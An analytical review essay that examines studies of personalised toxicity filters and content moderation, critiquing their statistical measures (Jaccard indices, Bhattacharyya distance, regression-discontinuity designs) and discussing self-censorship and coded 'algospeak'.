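A thread of 5,000 words with a vocabulary of 2,000 is close to the average thread in the study if each comment contains about 20 words, excluding stop words. The top word should appear about 611 times, which is 5,000 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000 (about 8.18). The 100th word should appear about 6 times and the 150th about 4 times.

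If four-fifths of the text is then deleted at random, the 100th most common word should appear an average of about 1.2 times in what remains, and the 150th about 0.8 times. The actual count for each will be a small whole number, possibly zero. If the two words originally appeared six and four times, and each appearance has a one-in-five chance of surviving, the rarer word will appear more often than the other about 23% of the time, and the two will tie about 31% of the time.

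Dozens of words with similar counts are close to the cutoff for the list. With these numbers, only about two-thirds of the original top 100 would remain, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.5. The community would seem to have changed its language a great deal, even though the deletion did not depend on what anyone wrote.

The real effect would be larger still, for two reasons. Filters delete whole comments, and people who use an unusual word often repeat it in the same comment, so one deletion can remove several occurrences. Removing stop words also removes the steepest part of the frequency curve, so the remaining words have closer counts.

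But the effect would be much smaller if Gürkan and colleagues combined all the threads from a forum before listing the words. Their description is ambiguous, because they mention the top 100 words in each dataset, which suggests one list per forum, but also talk about adjusting the threshold for each post. Combining the threads from r/mentalhealth would give about 255,000 words, again assuming 20 words per comment. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the 100th most common would appear about 240 times in the full text and about 49 times if four-fifths of the text were deleted at random. Only about five words would then drop off the list by chance, giving an index of about 0.9.

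If the lists are for single threads, chance alone could produce a large drop in the index. If they are for whole forums, a large drop would mean that the deleted comments used different words from the rest, unless the threshold was so low that hardly any text was left. In either case, a comparison with random deletion would have shown whether the drop was due to chance or to a real difference in word use.

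Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, calculated how slowly this small-sample bias shrinks as the amount of text grows. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of a family of measures that compare word frequencies, the bias is proportional to N^(−1 + 1/γ), where N is the number of words in the sample and γ describes how steeply word frequencies fall with rank. If γ is 1.5, ten times as much text only roughly halves the bias. In a simpler system with few rare symbols, the same increase would cut the bias to a tenth.

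They also show that the Jaccard index is closely related to the member of this family of measures that ignores word frequency. Giving more weight to frequent words makes the results more reliable. In their comparison of English books over two centuries, the most robust measure weighted each word by the square of its frequency. A study of filters could use such a measure instead of comparing only the hundred most common words.

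### From word lists to echo chambers

Even if chance played no part, a change in the list of most-used words would not by itself show that an echo chamber had formed. Gürkan and colleagues measured only the change in the list and assumed the link between that change and an echo chamber.

The words a community uses most may not reflect the ideas it discusses. If 100 supporters and 100 opponents of gun control all wrote about guns, police, crime and the law, a filter that deleted every opponent's comments could leave the list of most-used words almost unchanged. A filter that removed only insults could push several words off the list while leaving every argument in place. Habibi and colleagues make a similar point about measuring a debate by its topics, since one political side could vanish from every topic without changing each topic's share of the debate.

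To detect an echo chamber, researchers also need at least two groups, or some way to tell agreement from disagreement. Gürkan and colleagues compare a thread with a filtered version of the same thread. They didn't classify users or comments by political leaning, so they can't say whether the filter removed more comments from one side than from the other. In r/mentalhealth, it isn't obvious what the sides would be.

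They support their use of the Jaccard index by citing *Bridging Echo Chambers?* (Erickson, Yan and Huang, 2023), which used more than 58,000 posts and 3.4 million comments to compare how people in r/politics, r/democrats and r/Republican discussed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Low overlap between r/democrats and r/Republican would at least suggest that members of two political groups talk about the same event differently, but low overlap between a thread and its filtered version can't be interpreted that way. Comparing the words of Democrats and Republicans before and after filtering could show whether the filter makes the two groups' word use less similar.

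The filter in the Gürkan study was simulated, so nobody who wrote the comments ever saw a filtered thread. The researchers don't know whether commenters using the filter would have loosened the setting when they noticed how much was missing, gone elsewhere, or carried on as before. The study therefore shows which words a filter lets through, but not which words a community would use if its members had such filters.

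The Nextdoor trial by Grüning and Katsaros comes closer to answering this question because it involved real users. The filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% for 50,000 people, while another 50,000 saw everything. Over 60 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many posts and comments they wrote, or in how many of those were offensive. The researchers did not compare the groups' vocabularies, so filtering could still have changed the words people used. They also did not measure attitudes, and they say filtering might have changed how users saw their neighbours.

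Gürkan and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They describe their analysis as preliminary and warn that similarity between embeddings may be a poor measure of information loss because people interpret messages differently. They also note that they filtered existing discussions, whereas a real community would change over time, and that identifying echo chambers and filter bubbles would take a more advanced analysis of the communities. These limits are reasonable for a short conference paper, but they are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the study demonstrates that these tools could foster echo chambers and filter bubbles, "resulting in increased community polarization".

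### Comparing what two users see

Asymmetric information loss is about differences between users, so a better test would compare two users' filtered views with each other. If all users have the same toxicity classifier and differ only in where they set the threshold on a slider, a lenient user sees everything a strict user sees. Suppose a thread has 300 comments, of which the strict user sees 180 and the lenient user sees 285. The lenient user sees the same 180 comments as the strict user, plus 105 more.

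A filter slider can leave one person with a poorer version of a discussion, and it might tilt that version towards one side. But two people can't end up with entirely different discussions unless the one with the stricter setting sees nothing. In the usual picture of two echo chambers, by contrast, each side has its own sources and arguments that the other never meets.

A proper test would use settings that real people use. Researchers could work out what two users with different settings see in the same thread, then compare the words, the links and the share of comments on each side of the argument. They would then repeat the comparison many times, deleting the same numbers of comments at random. In the example above, they would remove 15 comments to imitate the lenient user's filter and a further 105 to imitate the strict user's. If the two users' real versions of the thread differ more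 than almost all the random pairs do, the cause must be which comments the filter removes, because the number removed is the same. This would show whether readers see fewer opinions, though not whether they become more polarised.

Some of the same researchers later studied what happens as users' settings diverge (Gurkan, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized Moderation Shapes Structural Asymmetry and Shared Cognition in Online Communities*). They found that greater divergence makes the visible content vary more between users. This is close to true by definition, since thresholds that are further apart let through sets of comments that differ more. They also found that this fragmentation weakens what they call shared cognition, roughly a common understanding of the discussion, particularly in communities that encourage debate and diverse perspectives.

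The second finding is more interesting, but the analysis is again computational. It estimates how far users could share an understanding from the text available to them, without using their own accounts of what they understood. Its results are more worrying for debating communities, whereas the 2023 study found the larger information loss in r/mentalhealth. The two studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but the difference suggests that the results depend a good deal on the choice of measure.

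How much this matters in practice depends on how many people change the default setting. Grüning and Katsaros also report an earlier Nextdoor trial in which the filter was on by default and users could switch it off for each post. They used the switch in fewer than 1% of the cases in which it appeared. The switch affected only a few comments in each thread, so people may have had little reason to use it. More people might use a permanent slider for the whole feed.

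People who change their settings are unlikely to be a random selection. In *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook*, Jhaver (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,061 people about toxicity settings and muting accounts, and examined how their choices relate to fear of missing out, social media addiction, social norms and trust in the platform's moderation. These factors could bias any observational comparison of people with strict and loose filters.

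Other recent work on personal moderation examines different risks and designs. Moscato, Hu and colleagues, in *Personalization up to a Point*, worry that fully personalised moderation lets too much through, including hate speech that is illegal in many countries. Gürkan and colleagues had suggested that language models could rewrite toxic comments while keeping their meaning, so that users would not have to lose those comments. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents a browser extension that similarly transforms unwanted content.

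Users of this extension describe in their own words what they want to avoid, and a language model prompts them to be more specific. If someone wants to filter political content, for instance, it may prompt them to choose between all political topics and only some, such as discussions of civilian casualties. Users can also export their filters and share them with their communities.

Such filters select by subject as well as by tone, so what one person sees is no longer necessarily a subset of what another sees. If each party's supporters shared a filter that hid news of their own side's scandals, each group would miss things that the other could see. That is much closer to Sunstein's Daily Me than a toxicity slider is. Comparing the two groups' word lists might reveal this difference, because a filter that removes a subject also removes the words people need to discuss it.

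## Does removing toxic posts narrow the range of topics and ideas?

A list of common words is a crude record of what people discuss. Habibi and colleagues tried to capture meaning instead by placing 5 million tweets in an embedding space and measuring how the whole collection changed when they deleted the toxic ones. Deleting toxic tweets clearly changed the collection, whereas deleting the same number at random had no effect. In the March 2026 version of *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, they compare the size of this change to removing 4 out of 67 topics from the debate, although no topic actually disappeared.

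### Five million political tweets

The tweets came from a representative sample of American Twitter users, which other researchers had drawn in 2015 by picking account numbers at random. Of the 498,901 users, 432,882 still had active accounts at the start of 2022. Habibi and colleagues collected about 400 million of these users' tweets, going back to 2014. They dropped retweets and non-English tweets, trained a classifier to identify political tweets, and drew 5 million of those at random.

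They then scored each tweet with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold. The average score was 0.19. A threshold of 0.9 removed 1% of the tweets, 0.8 removed 3%, and 0.5, the strictest they tried, removed 10%. These thresholds are all far milder than the 0.1 threshold at which the top-100 word lists changed on Reddit. Twitter had already deleted some of the worst tweets, so the study estimates the effect of filtering beyond the platform's own.

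BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, turned each of the 5 million tweets in the collection into an embedding of 768 numbers, so the collection forms a cloud of points in 768 dimensions. A filter that deletes points evenly makes the cloud thinner but keeps its shape, while one that deletes mainly from certain regions moves the cloud's centre or changes its shape.

### The distance between two clouds

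Habibi and colleagues compare the clouds using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. For distributions with densities p and q:

overlap = ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx

distance = −ln(overlap)

Two identical distributions have an overlap of 1 and so a distance of 0. As two distributions become less alike, their overlap falls towards 0 and the distance between them grows without limit.

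It is hard to calculate this integral directly in 768 dimensions. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat each cloud as a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, which needs only a centre and a spread to describe it. Lu (2020), in *Information Mandala*, gives the standard formula for this case, which is equivalent to:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) ]

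Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the clouds before and after filtering. The covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ measure how widely each cloud spreads in every direction, and Σ is their average.

The first term measures how far the centre has moved relative to the width of the cloud, so a shift counts for more in directions where tweets differ little.

The second term measures the change in spread. The determinant, det, condenses a covariance matrix into a single number, the generalised variance, which is larger when the cloud fills more space. (The equation in the working paper has no logarithm in this term. That must be a misprint, because two identical clouds would then be half a unit apart, and the paper itself puts them at zero.)

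A one-dimensional example shows how the second term behaves. Suppose the centre stays put and the variance falls from 1 to 0.81, so the standard deviation falls by a tenth. The average variance is 0.905, and the square root of the product of the two variances is 0.9. Their ratio is about 1.0056, and the second term, half the logarithm of that ratio, is about 0.003. It would be the same if the variance had risen from 0.81 to 1, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a collection has become narrower or wider.

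Small changes in variance add up across many dimensions. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) calculates the second term for clouds that spread equally in all directions, where it equals the one-dimensional value multiplied by the number of dimensions. The same fall in variance in all 768 dimensions would give a distance of about 2.1.

### What a threshold of 0.8 removes

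Deleting any number of tweets at random left the distance at practically zero. Deleting toxic tweets increased it, and stricter thresholds increased it more. This comparison, which the word-list study lacked, shows that the change came from which tweets were deleted rather than how many.

At a threshold of 0.8, the distance was about 0.07. The paper's text gives 0.7, but the axes of the two plots showing this result stop at 0.20 and 0.10, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

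Habibi and colleagues give two benchmarks for judging how large a distance of 0.07 is. For one, they used a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, to sort the tweets into 67 topics such as voting, guns and the Supreme Court. They then deleted between one and five topics, choosing them at random 25 times for each number and averaging the results. Deleting four topics changed the cloud about as much as the filter did. Four topics made up 6% of the tweets, twice as many as the filter removed, so the filter changed the cloud about twice as much per tweet removed.

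For their other benchmark, they deleted the tweets farthest from the centre of the cloud, which causes close to the largest change possible from deleting a given number of tweets. Removing toxic tweets produced about 20% of that change.

The filter removed tweets from across the debate, but insults against politicians lost the largest share, and tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost a lot. Even among the insults, only about one tweet in ten seems to have scored above 0.8, so most tweets on every topic survived. A substantial fraction of users had posted some highly toxic tweets, so the loss wasn't confined to a few abusive accounts.

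When the researchers left out the topic of insults, the results were almost the same. They also got similar results with toxicity scores from two other classifiers, with German and Italian tweets, and when they gave more weight to tweets with more retweets. Three other embedding models showed the same pattern. The paper describes the changes as similar in size too, but the plot for these models runs up to 0.6 instead of 0.2. At least one model therefore probably gives much larger distances, which makes the pattern more trustworthy than any particular number.

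### How much narrower did the debate become?

About 96% of the distance came from a change in how varied the tweets were, and only 4% from a change in the average tweet.

The distance doesn't show whether the range of content widened or narrowed, so Habibi and colleagues also compared the generalised variance, a measure of spread, before and after filtering. It fell when they removed toxic tweets and stayed the same when they removed tweets at random. They conclude that the filter deletes outliers, and that this is a loss because outliers represent positions people express less often online.

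On the plot, the logarithm of the ratio drops to about −3.5 at a threshold of 0.5, which means that the generalised variance shrank to about 3% of its original value. But the generalised variance multiplies together the variances in 768 directions, so a slight narrowing in each direction greatly reduces the product. If the cloud narrowed evenly, the variance in each direction fell by less than half a percent.

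An even narrowing would also have produced a distance of only about 0.001, while the plotted distance at that threshold is close to 0.2. The filter must therefore have changed the spread very unevenly. It may have narrowed the spread a lot in a few directions, or narrowed it in some and widened it in others. Either way, most of the distance comes from a change in the shape of the debate, and very little from a general loss of variety.

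The distance also exaggerates how much the two collections differ. If a filter keeps a share k of the tweets, the true overlap between the full and filtered collections is at least √k. It equals √k when toxicity depends only on a tweet's position in the cloud, because the surviving tweets then keep their relative proportions, and it is higher otherwise. A filter that keeps 97% of tweets therefore leaves an overlap of at least 98.5%, or a distance of at most 0.015.

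The reported distance is more than four times this maximum. The excess must come from treating both clouds as normal distributions, even though the researchers found no sign of non-normality in the 50,000 tweets they tested. This does not invalidate the comparisons with random deletion and with whole topics, because those use the same formula, but 0.07 does not mean that the debate lost 7% of its content.

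### Did the filter remove only rude wording?

Toxicity filters remove rude language by design. If the cloud of posts changed only because it contained less swearing, few people would mind. Habibi and colleagues tested in two ways whether the filter also removed content that somebody could have expressed politely.

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5, with instructions to make it less toxic while changing as little as possible. The average toxicity score of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The rewritten tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals, which is less impressive than it sounds because the average similarity between any two tweets in the collection is already about 0.7.

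Replacing toxic tweets with polite versions changed the cloud less than deleting them did. The difference was small at high thresholds, where many tweets contained little except insults, and grew as the threshold fell. Habibi and colleagues reason that if deletion changed the cloud only by removing rude wording, replacement would have changed it just as much.

This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because the language model had instructions to change little. Each rewritten tweet was therefore bound to stay near the original in the embedding space, which made a smaller distance almost guaranteed. The result shows that the rewritten tweets resemble the originals, but not that readers would take the same point from them.

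The other test removes rudeness from the embeddings themselves. The researchers compared the embeddings of highly toxic tweets with those of their polite versions and found the ten main directions in which they differed. They then flattened the cloud of embeddings along those directions, as a shadow keeps an object's outline but loses its height. A rude tweet and its polite version should then have nearly the same position.

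Deleting the toxic tweets still changed the flattened cloud considerably, though somewhat less than it changed the original one. The change was virtually identical to the one produced by first making all the toxic tweets polite and then deleting them.

This result also depends on the rewritten tweets. If the language model dropped part of a tweet's meaning, the test counts that part as rudeness. Habibi and colleagues got similar results using only the toxicity scores instead of the rewrites. For each of the 768 dimensions, they subtracted the average value for tweets with a similar score, so that rude and polite tweets had the same average position.

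But almost all of the distance comes from spread, which subtracting averages does not equalise. If there are more ways to insult people than to disagree politely, toxic tweets could still be unusually scattered, and deleting them would still change the spread. Together, the two tests and the uneven losses across topics make it likely that the filter removes subject matter as well as swearing, but they don't show how much of the change is due to each.

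### When a polite version means something else

Rewriting toxic posts would let a platform reduce toxicity while deleting less. Habibi and colleagues give five examples that show how much the results can vary.

In one tweet, the writer swears at the 60 million or more Americans who, in the writer's view, voted for something racist and hateful. The polite version keeps that accusation and ends with a statement of strong disagreement with them. The writer would probably accept it as a fair but weak version of the original.

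Another tweet accuses the founder of a religion of several serious crimes. The polite version says only that people have described this person in various ways, some of them controversial. This removes the accusation and leaves nothing that a supporter or opponent might want to answer.

Two other rewritten tweets have the opposite fault. Their message is as hostile as before, but they would now get past a filter more easily. In the original of the first, the writer sarcastically thanks the Auschwitz Museum for its hospitality towards Jews during the Second World War, then openly declares hatred of them. The language model turned the declaration into a remark about having strong feelings, but kept the sarcasm and an admiring reference to Hitler. In the original of the second, the writer suggests putting a president's supporters on an island together, and lists them by race and sexuality. The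 polite version uses more respectful names for the groups but still suggests putting them on an island.

The effects also depend on the topic. Rewriting toxic tweets distorted discussions of racism and the police most, tweets about Trump or the government moderately, and tweets about education or voting very little. For each topic, Habibi and colleagues also divided the distance after deletion by the distance after rewriting. The ratio seems to have ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6, so in some topics rewriting apparently changed the discussion more than deletion did. Rewriting works best for subjects that people are sometimes rude about but can discuss without rude words.

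Making these tweets polite may not reduce their audience. Statistical models trained on past likes and retweets predicted slightly more engagement for the polite versions than the originals had received. The models could not account for how people would feel about a platform changing their words, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users might find this intrusive or manipulative.

### Could simpler measures do the job?

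Habibi and colleagues illustrate their results by counting how many tweets about each topic the filter removes. Although this is much easier than their main method, they don't rely on it, partly because topic models depend on settings such as minimum topic size and can produce different output each time they run on the same data.

More importantly, topic counts don't measure what people say about a topic. Suppose a platform has 1,000 tweets about immigration and 1,000 about taxes, and each side of politics wrote half of each. If a filter deletes everything from one side, 500 tweets about each topic remain, so each topic's share is still half.

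The average cosine similarity between tweets is no better, since it hardly changed when the researchers deleted toxic tweets. It also takes a lot of computation because it requires comparing every tweet with every other. Five million tweets form about 12.5 trillion pairs, so the researchers had to use a sample of 500,000 tweets.

The Bhattacharyya distance avoids these problems, but it may also miss when one side disappears. Embeddings are a poor guide to stance, so the two sides' tweets may have nearly the same embeddings. Deleting all of one side's tweets would then barely change their overall distribution.

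The distance is also unsuitable for small collections. If there are fewer texts than embedding dimensions, the points can't span the space, so the generalised variance is zero and the formula doesn't work. A typical Reddit thread of a few hundred comments is too small for 768-dimensional embeddings unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions.

### Variety is not balance

The distance can show that some of the range of meaning was lost, but not whose tweets were removed. Removing five tweets from each side of an evenly split debate could change the spread of meaning as much as removing ten from one side, but only the second would make the debate more one-sided.

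Habibi and colleagues did not sort the tweets by political side, so their results fit either case. A filter could reduce variety while making a debate more balanced, if the outliers it removed came mostly from the larger side. Echo chambers depend on whether people meet opposing views, and measuring how widely tweets differ in meaning doesn't show whether they do.

The study also describes 5 million tweets from across the platform rather than what any one user sees. Someone who follows mainly polite accounts might notice no difference after filtering, while someone who follows anti-racism activists might lose a lot. Weighting tweets by retweets partly accounts for popularity, but it doesn't reconstruct anyone's feed.

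Finally, the deletions happened only in the researchers' copy of the data, and the study deliberately leaves out how users would react.

Evidence from real moderation is less worrying. Bocconi University's *Moderating without Censuring* describes research on NetzDG, a German law that makes platforms responsible for removing hateful content. The law reduced hate speech and hate crimes, and the researchers found no major disruption of political discourse. This is compatible with the Twitter study, because a law and a toxicity threshold may catch quite different posts. The researchers caution that long-term effects on self-censorship need more study.

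### When people report racism

The losses in the topic of racism are especially hard to interpret, because the topic model groups racist abuse with posts by people describing abuse they have suffered. It can't show how much of the loss comes from each. Filters are meant to remove the abuse, but removing the other posts hides the experiences of the people the filters should protect.

Classifiers have trouble telling an insult from an account of one, because the account often repeats the insult. Habibi and colleagues point out that classifiers can also wrongly flag posts because of swear words or innocent words that often appear near hate speech. Perspective made the latter mistake early on, when it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

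These mistakes appear to affect real users. According to *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Facebook and Nextdoor have reportedly removed posts in which Black users described their own experiences of racism, sometimes through automated filters and sometimes through moderators. The paper also notes that some Black people already keep such experiences off social media because they fear harassment or expect others to dismiss them.

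Habibi and colleagues note that the heavy losses in this topic fit earlier research that ran real posts from a neighbourhood network through five widely used moderation algorithms. All five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism.

The five included large language models that were recent at the time. Many sites are now replacing Perspective with such models, which can consider more context but evidently didn't use it well enough to avoid this mistake. Newer models may do better, and an operator can write a policy that explicitly protects posts describing discrimination. Returning to human judgement would not be a simple solution, because the network's users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

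## Do people write differently when their posts may be removed?

The Reddit and Twitter studies filtered copies of old posts, so the people who had written them could not react. On a live platform, someone who loses a post may respond in several ways:

- They comply, posting as often as before but keeping to the rules.
- They fall silent, posting less or avoiding risky subjects.
- They leave the forum.
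- They make the same point in different words.
- They carry on breaking the rules.

When people keep quiet or leave the platform, the range of views expressed narrows unless others make the same points. When people comply with the rules, the range may or may not narrow, because someone who stops insulting others could keep making the same argument or drop that too. People who reword their posts to avoid removal still express the same views, and may add to the vocabulary in use.

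### Silence is hard to count

*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) defines self-censorship as withholding or altering what one says to avoid backlash or sanctions. In *Who, Why, and How* (2026), Zhou, Young and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a steep drop in posting. They collected 11.8 million cases from 2021 to 2025 in which Reddit moderators publicly told a user why they had removed something, and counted that user's posts before and after. They classed users who posted far less as probably self-censoring, users whose posts moderators kept removing as resisting, and the rest as complying.

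The probability that a user is self-censoring is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))), where x = ln(posts after / posts before)

For someone with 20 posts before the removal, including the removed one, the probability is about 52% if they post three times in an equally long period afterwards, 16% if they post ten times and 7% if they post 20 times. It would still be 7% if those 20 posts avoided every controversial subject they used to write about. The measure also doesn't distinguish people who are holding back from people who got bored or moved to another forum.

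Removals by bots led to the most compliance and the least self-censorship, while removals by a moderator team's shared account led to the most self-censorship. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people withdraw when they face an impersonal institution. Bots may also handle easier cases, such as posts with badly formatted titles, which users can fix and repost. Everyone in the data had lost a post, so the comparison shows which kind of removal leads to the most self-censorship, but not how much people would have posted if their posts had stayed up.

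People may also hold back because they fear how other users will react. If so, more privacy should make them bolder, but engagement with risky content did not increase after X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. This is only weak evidence about what people are willing to write, because liking a post takes much less courage than writing one.

### Comments that moderators had not yet removed

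In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of a removal. They studied r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its moderators remove comments for being rude, lacking substance or failing to challenge the original post, but not for their topic. The commenter usually gets a public explanation and can appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

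The moderators gave the researchers all the comments they had removed between January 2015 and March 2018, nearly 23,000. For 2,752 of these removals, the researchers compared the user's last ten comments before the removed one with their first ten after the removal. Afterwards, these users broke fewer rules, swore less and wrote longer comments. They also won more "deltas", which users award for comments that changed their minds.

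Some of this improvement would probably have happened whatever the moderators did. People lose their temper and calm down again without help, and these users had been breaking the rules more and more often before the offending comment.

Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with this problem by using delays in moderation. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, and some users wrote another comment in the meantime. The team compared that comment with the same user's first one after the removal. Because people may calm down during those hours anyway, the researchers also tracked matched users whose offending comments stayed up slightly longer.

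Suppose 10% of the first group's comments break the rules before the removal and 5% after it, while the matched users' rate falls from 10% to 9% over the same hours. One point of the first group's five-point drop would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the removal is the other four points.

With this method, removal still reduced rule-breaking, both in the discussion where it happened (1,139 pairs of users) and elsewhere in the subreddit (775 pairs). The change in swearing was no longer statistically significant. Within the same discussion, users wrote longer comments after a removal, but matched users whose comments were still up did too, so the removals did not cause the increase.

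The researchers also considered the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words, but dropped it when they reorganised their hypotheses. The study therefore provides evidence about swearing and length but not about variety of vocabulary. It also covers only one comment before the removal and one after, and only users who kept posting.

Users who lost a comment left the subreddit at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for how active they had been. If the people who left held unusual opinions, the range of views narrowed even though nobody who stayed wrote differently. The researchers could not tell whether the subreddit had lost productive or disruptive members.

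### Just above and just below the cut-off

Automatic filters act at once, so researchers cannot use a delay before removal to study their effects. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used the filter's thresholds instead. They analysed 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

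Comments that score just below the higher threshold carry almost the same risk as those just above it. Which side a comment falls on is close to random, so comparing what happens next is nearly as good as an experiment. The researchers used comments that scored within 0.05 of the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the most weight to the closest ones.

The threshold is not a perfect divide, because users can report comments that score below it and other systems spare some that score above it. The researchers therefore calculated:

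effect of a deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted there

Suppose authors just above the threshold break the rules 0.06 fewer times in the following week, and deletion is 50 percentage points more common there. Each deletion then prevents 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations.

The next table shows the main results. An "intervention" is a further comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

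| What the researchers counted | Average just below the threshold | Effect of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| First-time offenders: interventions in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments so far: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments so far: later interventions | 1.5 | −0.95 |

In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders wrote about a third fewer comments but committed about half as many violations, so posting less doesn't fully explain the drop in violations. After 28 days, the effect on violations remained, while the effect on commenting had shrunk to about two fewer comments, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 fewer to 6 more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people gradually went back to posting as much as before. The interval is wide, but even in its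 worst case, the weekly loss of comments after the first week would be less than half the loss during it, so most of the drop in commenting was probably temporary.

The effect on threads tells us more about whether filters narrow discussion. When Facebook deleted a comment early in a discussion, about 13 fewer comments followed, about 7 of them from people other than the deleted comment's author. These people had received no warning and saw no trace of the deleted comment, so they most likely wrote less because it was no longer there to argue with. Interventions in the thread fell by a larger proportion than comments did, so violations were overrepresented among the missing comments. But most of the missing comments must have been within the rules, since even in threads just below the threshold for deletion, only about one later comment in 18 led to an intervention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues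 did not measure words or opinions, so nobody knows whether the missing comments contained arguments that the rest of the thread lacked. In longer threads, deletion had no clear effect.

At the lower threshold, however, hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on the thread. Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook notified authors only when it deleted their comments. Their Nextdoor trial, which hid nearly all offensive posts from readers, also left people's writing unchanged, even though it could have detected effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. An earlier trial there had the same result, but its filter acted only after users had reported a comment, so it cut views of offensive comments by just 12%.

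The Nextdoor experiment randomised what people read, whereas the Facebook study covered people whose own comments the platform had hidden. Neither kind of filtering changed how much people wrote or how often they broke the rules. Plausibly, people change their behaviour when a platform reprimands them, but not when it filters without telling them. However, the comments near the deletion threshold were also worse than those near the hiding threshold, which might explain why the effects differ.

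### New words for restricted subjects

Users can react to filtering that they only suspect. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes people who worry that TikTok will suppress videos containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead", and who therefore write these words in code, known as algospeak. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) similarly describes communities that create their own language to protect themselves from further restrictions.

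*Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a work on New Zealand dialects, treats algospeak as a form of word formation and gives the example of "leg booty community" for the LGBT community. Chinese activists have also developed metaphors and coded language to discuss what state censors suppress, according to *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026). The paper adds that research on this deals almost exclusively with authoritarian states, although private platforms now put protesters in democracies under similar pressure.

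The best numbers come from Instagram, which blocked searches for some tags popular with people who promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary, new variants of 17 banned tags appeared, and people used them more often than the originals. Posts with the variants also contained more self-loathing and self-harm. Instagram had only blocked searches for the tags and left the posts up, so the results may not apply to filters that delete posts.

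A follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), found that variant spellings became more common over time and moved further from the standard ones. Newcomers drove the change. Those who adopted the most unusual spellings tended to stay in the community longer, and posts with such spellings got more likes. The restrictions may have started the change, but by then the spellings had probably also become a way for users to show they belonged.

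*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) warns that extremely strict moderation of eating disorder communities can silence people's own stories and remove support they need. In the same community, the most committed members may invent new tags while others stop posting.

Coded wording can also distort the language measures used to detect echo chambers. A program that counts distinct words will treat ten spellings of one tag as ten words and record a richer vocabulary, although people are expressing the same idea. If only one political camp adopts a code, its speech will become easier to tell apart from the other camp's, even if neither has changed its opinions.

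Coded words can, however, contribute to a real echo chamber by keeping outsiders away, so a community's audience can shrink even as its vocabulary grows. Some TikTok users choose coded words so that only certain people will understand them. Someone who searches for the ordinary word may never find the discussion, and someone who comes across it may not be able to follow it.

### Language was changing anyway

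Moderation may also affect more ordinary words. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) mentions earlier research in which users who stayed on a platform after moderators intervened shifted from "we" to "they". Other research found that people referred less to their own group. Such changes could mean that people feel less attached to their group or talk more about their opponents. The changes could also have little to do with moderation, because online writing is always changing.

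Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*, analysed about 300 million English comments from eight platforms over 34 years. Besides counting distinct words, they used Yule's K, which rises as a text repeats the same words more:

K = 10,000 × [Σ V(i) · (i/N)² − 1/N]

Here N is the total number of words and V(i) is the number of distinct words that appear exactly i times. A text of ten different words has a K of 0. If one word appears three times and seven others appear once each, K is 600. Unlike most measures of lexical variety, K hardly depends on how long the text is.

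Comments on Facebook, Usenet (an early system of discussion groups) and Voat (a site similar to Reddit) came to contain fewer distinct words. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) stayed about the same, so the decline was mainly due to shorter comments. Newer comments on Twitter and YouTube contained more distinct words. On Twitter, this may be partly because the platform doubled its character limit in 2017.

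K also rose over time, which Di Marco and colleagues interpret as a loss of lexical richness, but the relationship is weak. When the other measures in their model are equal, a comment whose K is one standard deviation higher is on average about a month newer on Facebook, and only three or four days newer on the other platforms. The evidence for shorter comments is much stronger than the evidence for poorer vocabulary. Individual users also kept adding new words at a nearly constant rate.

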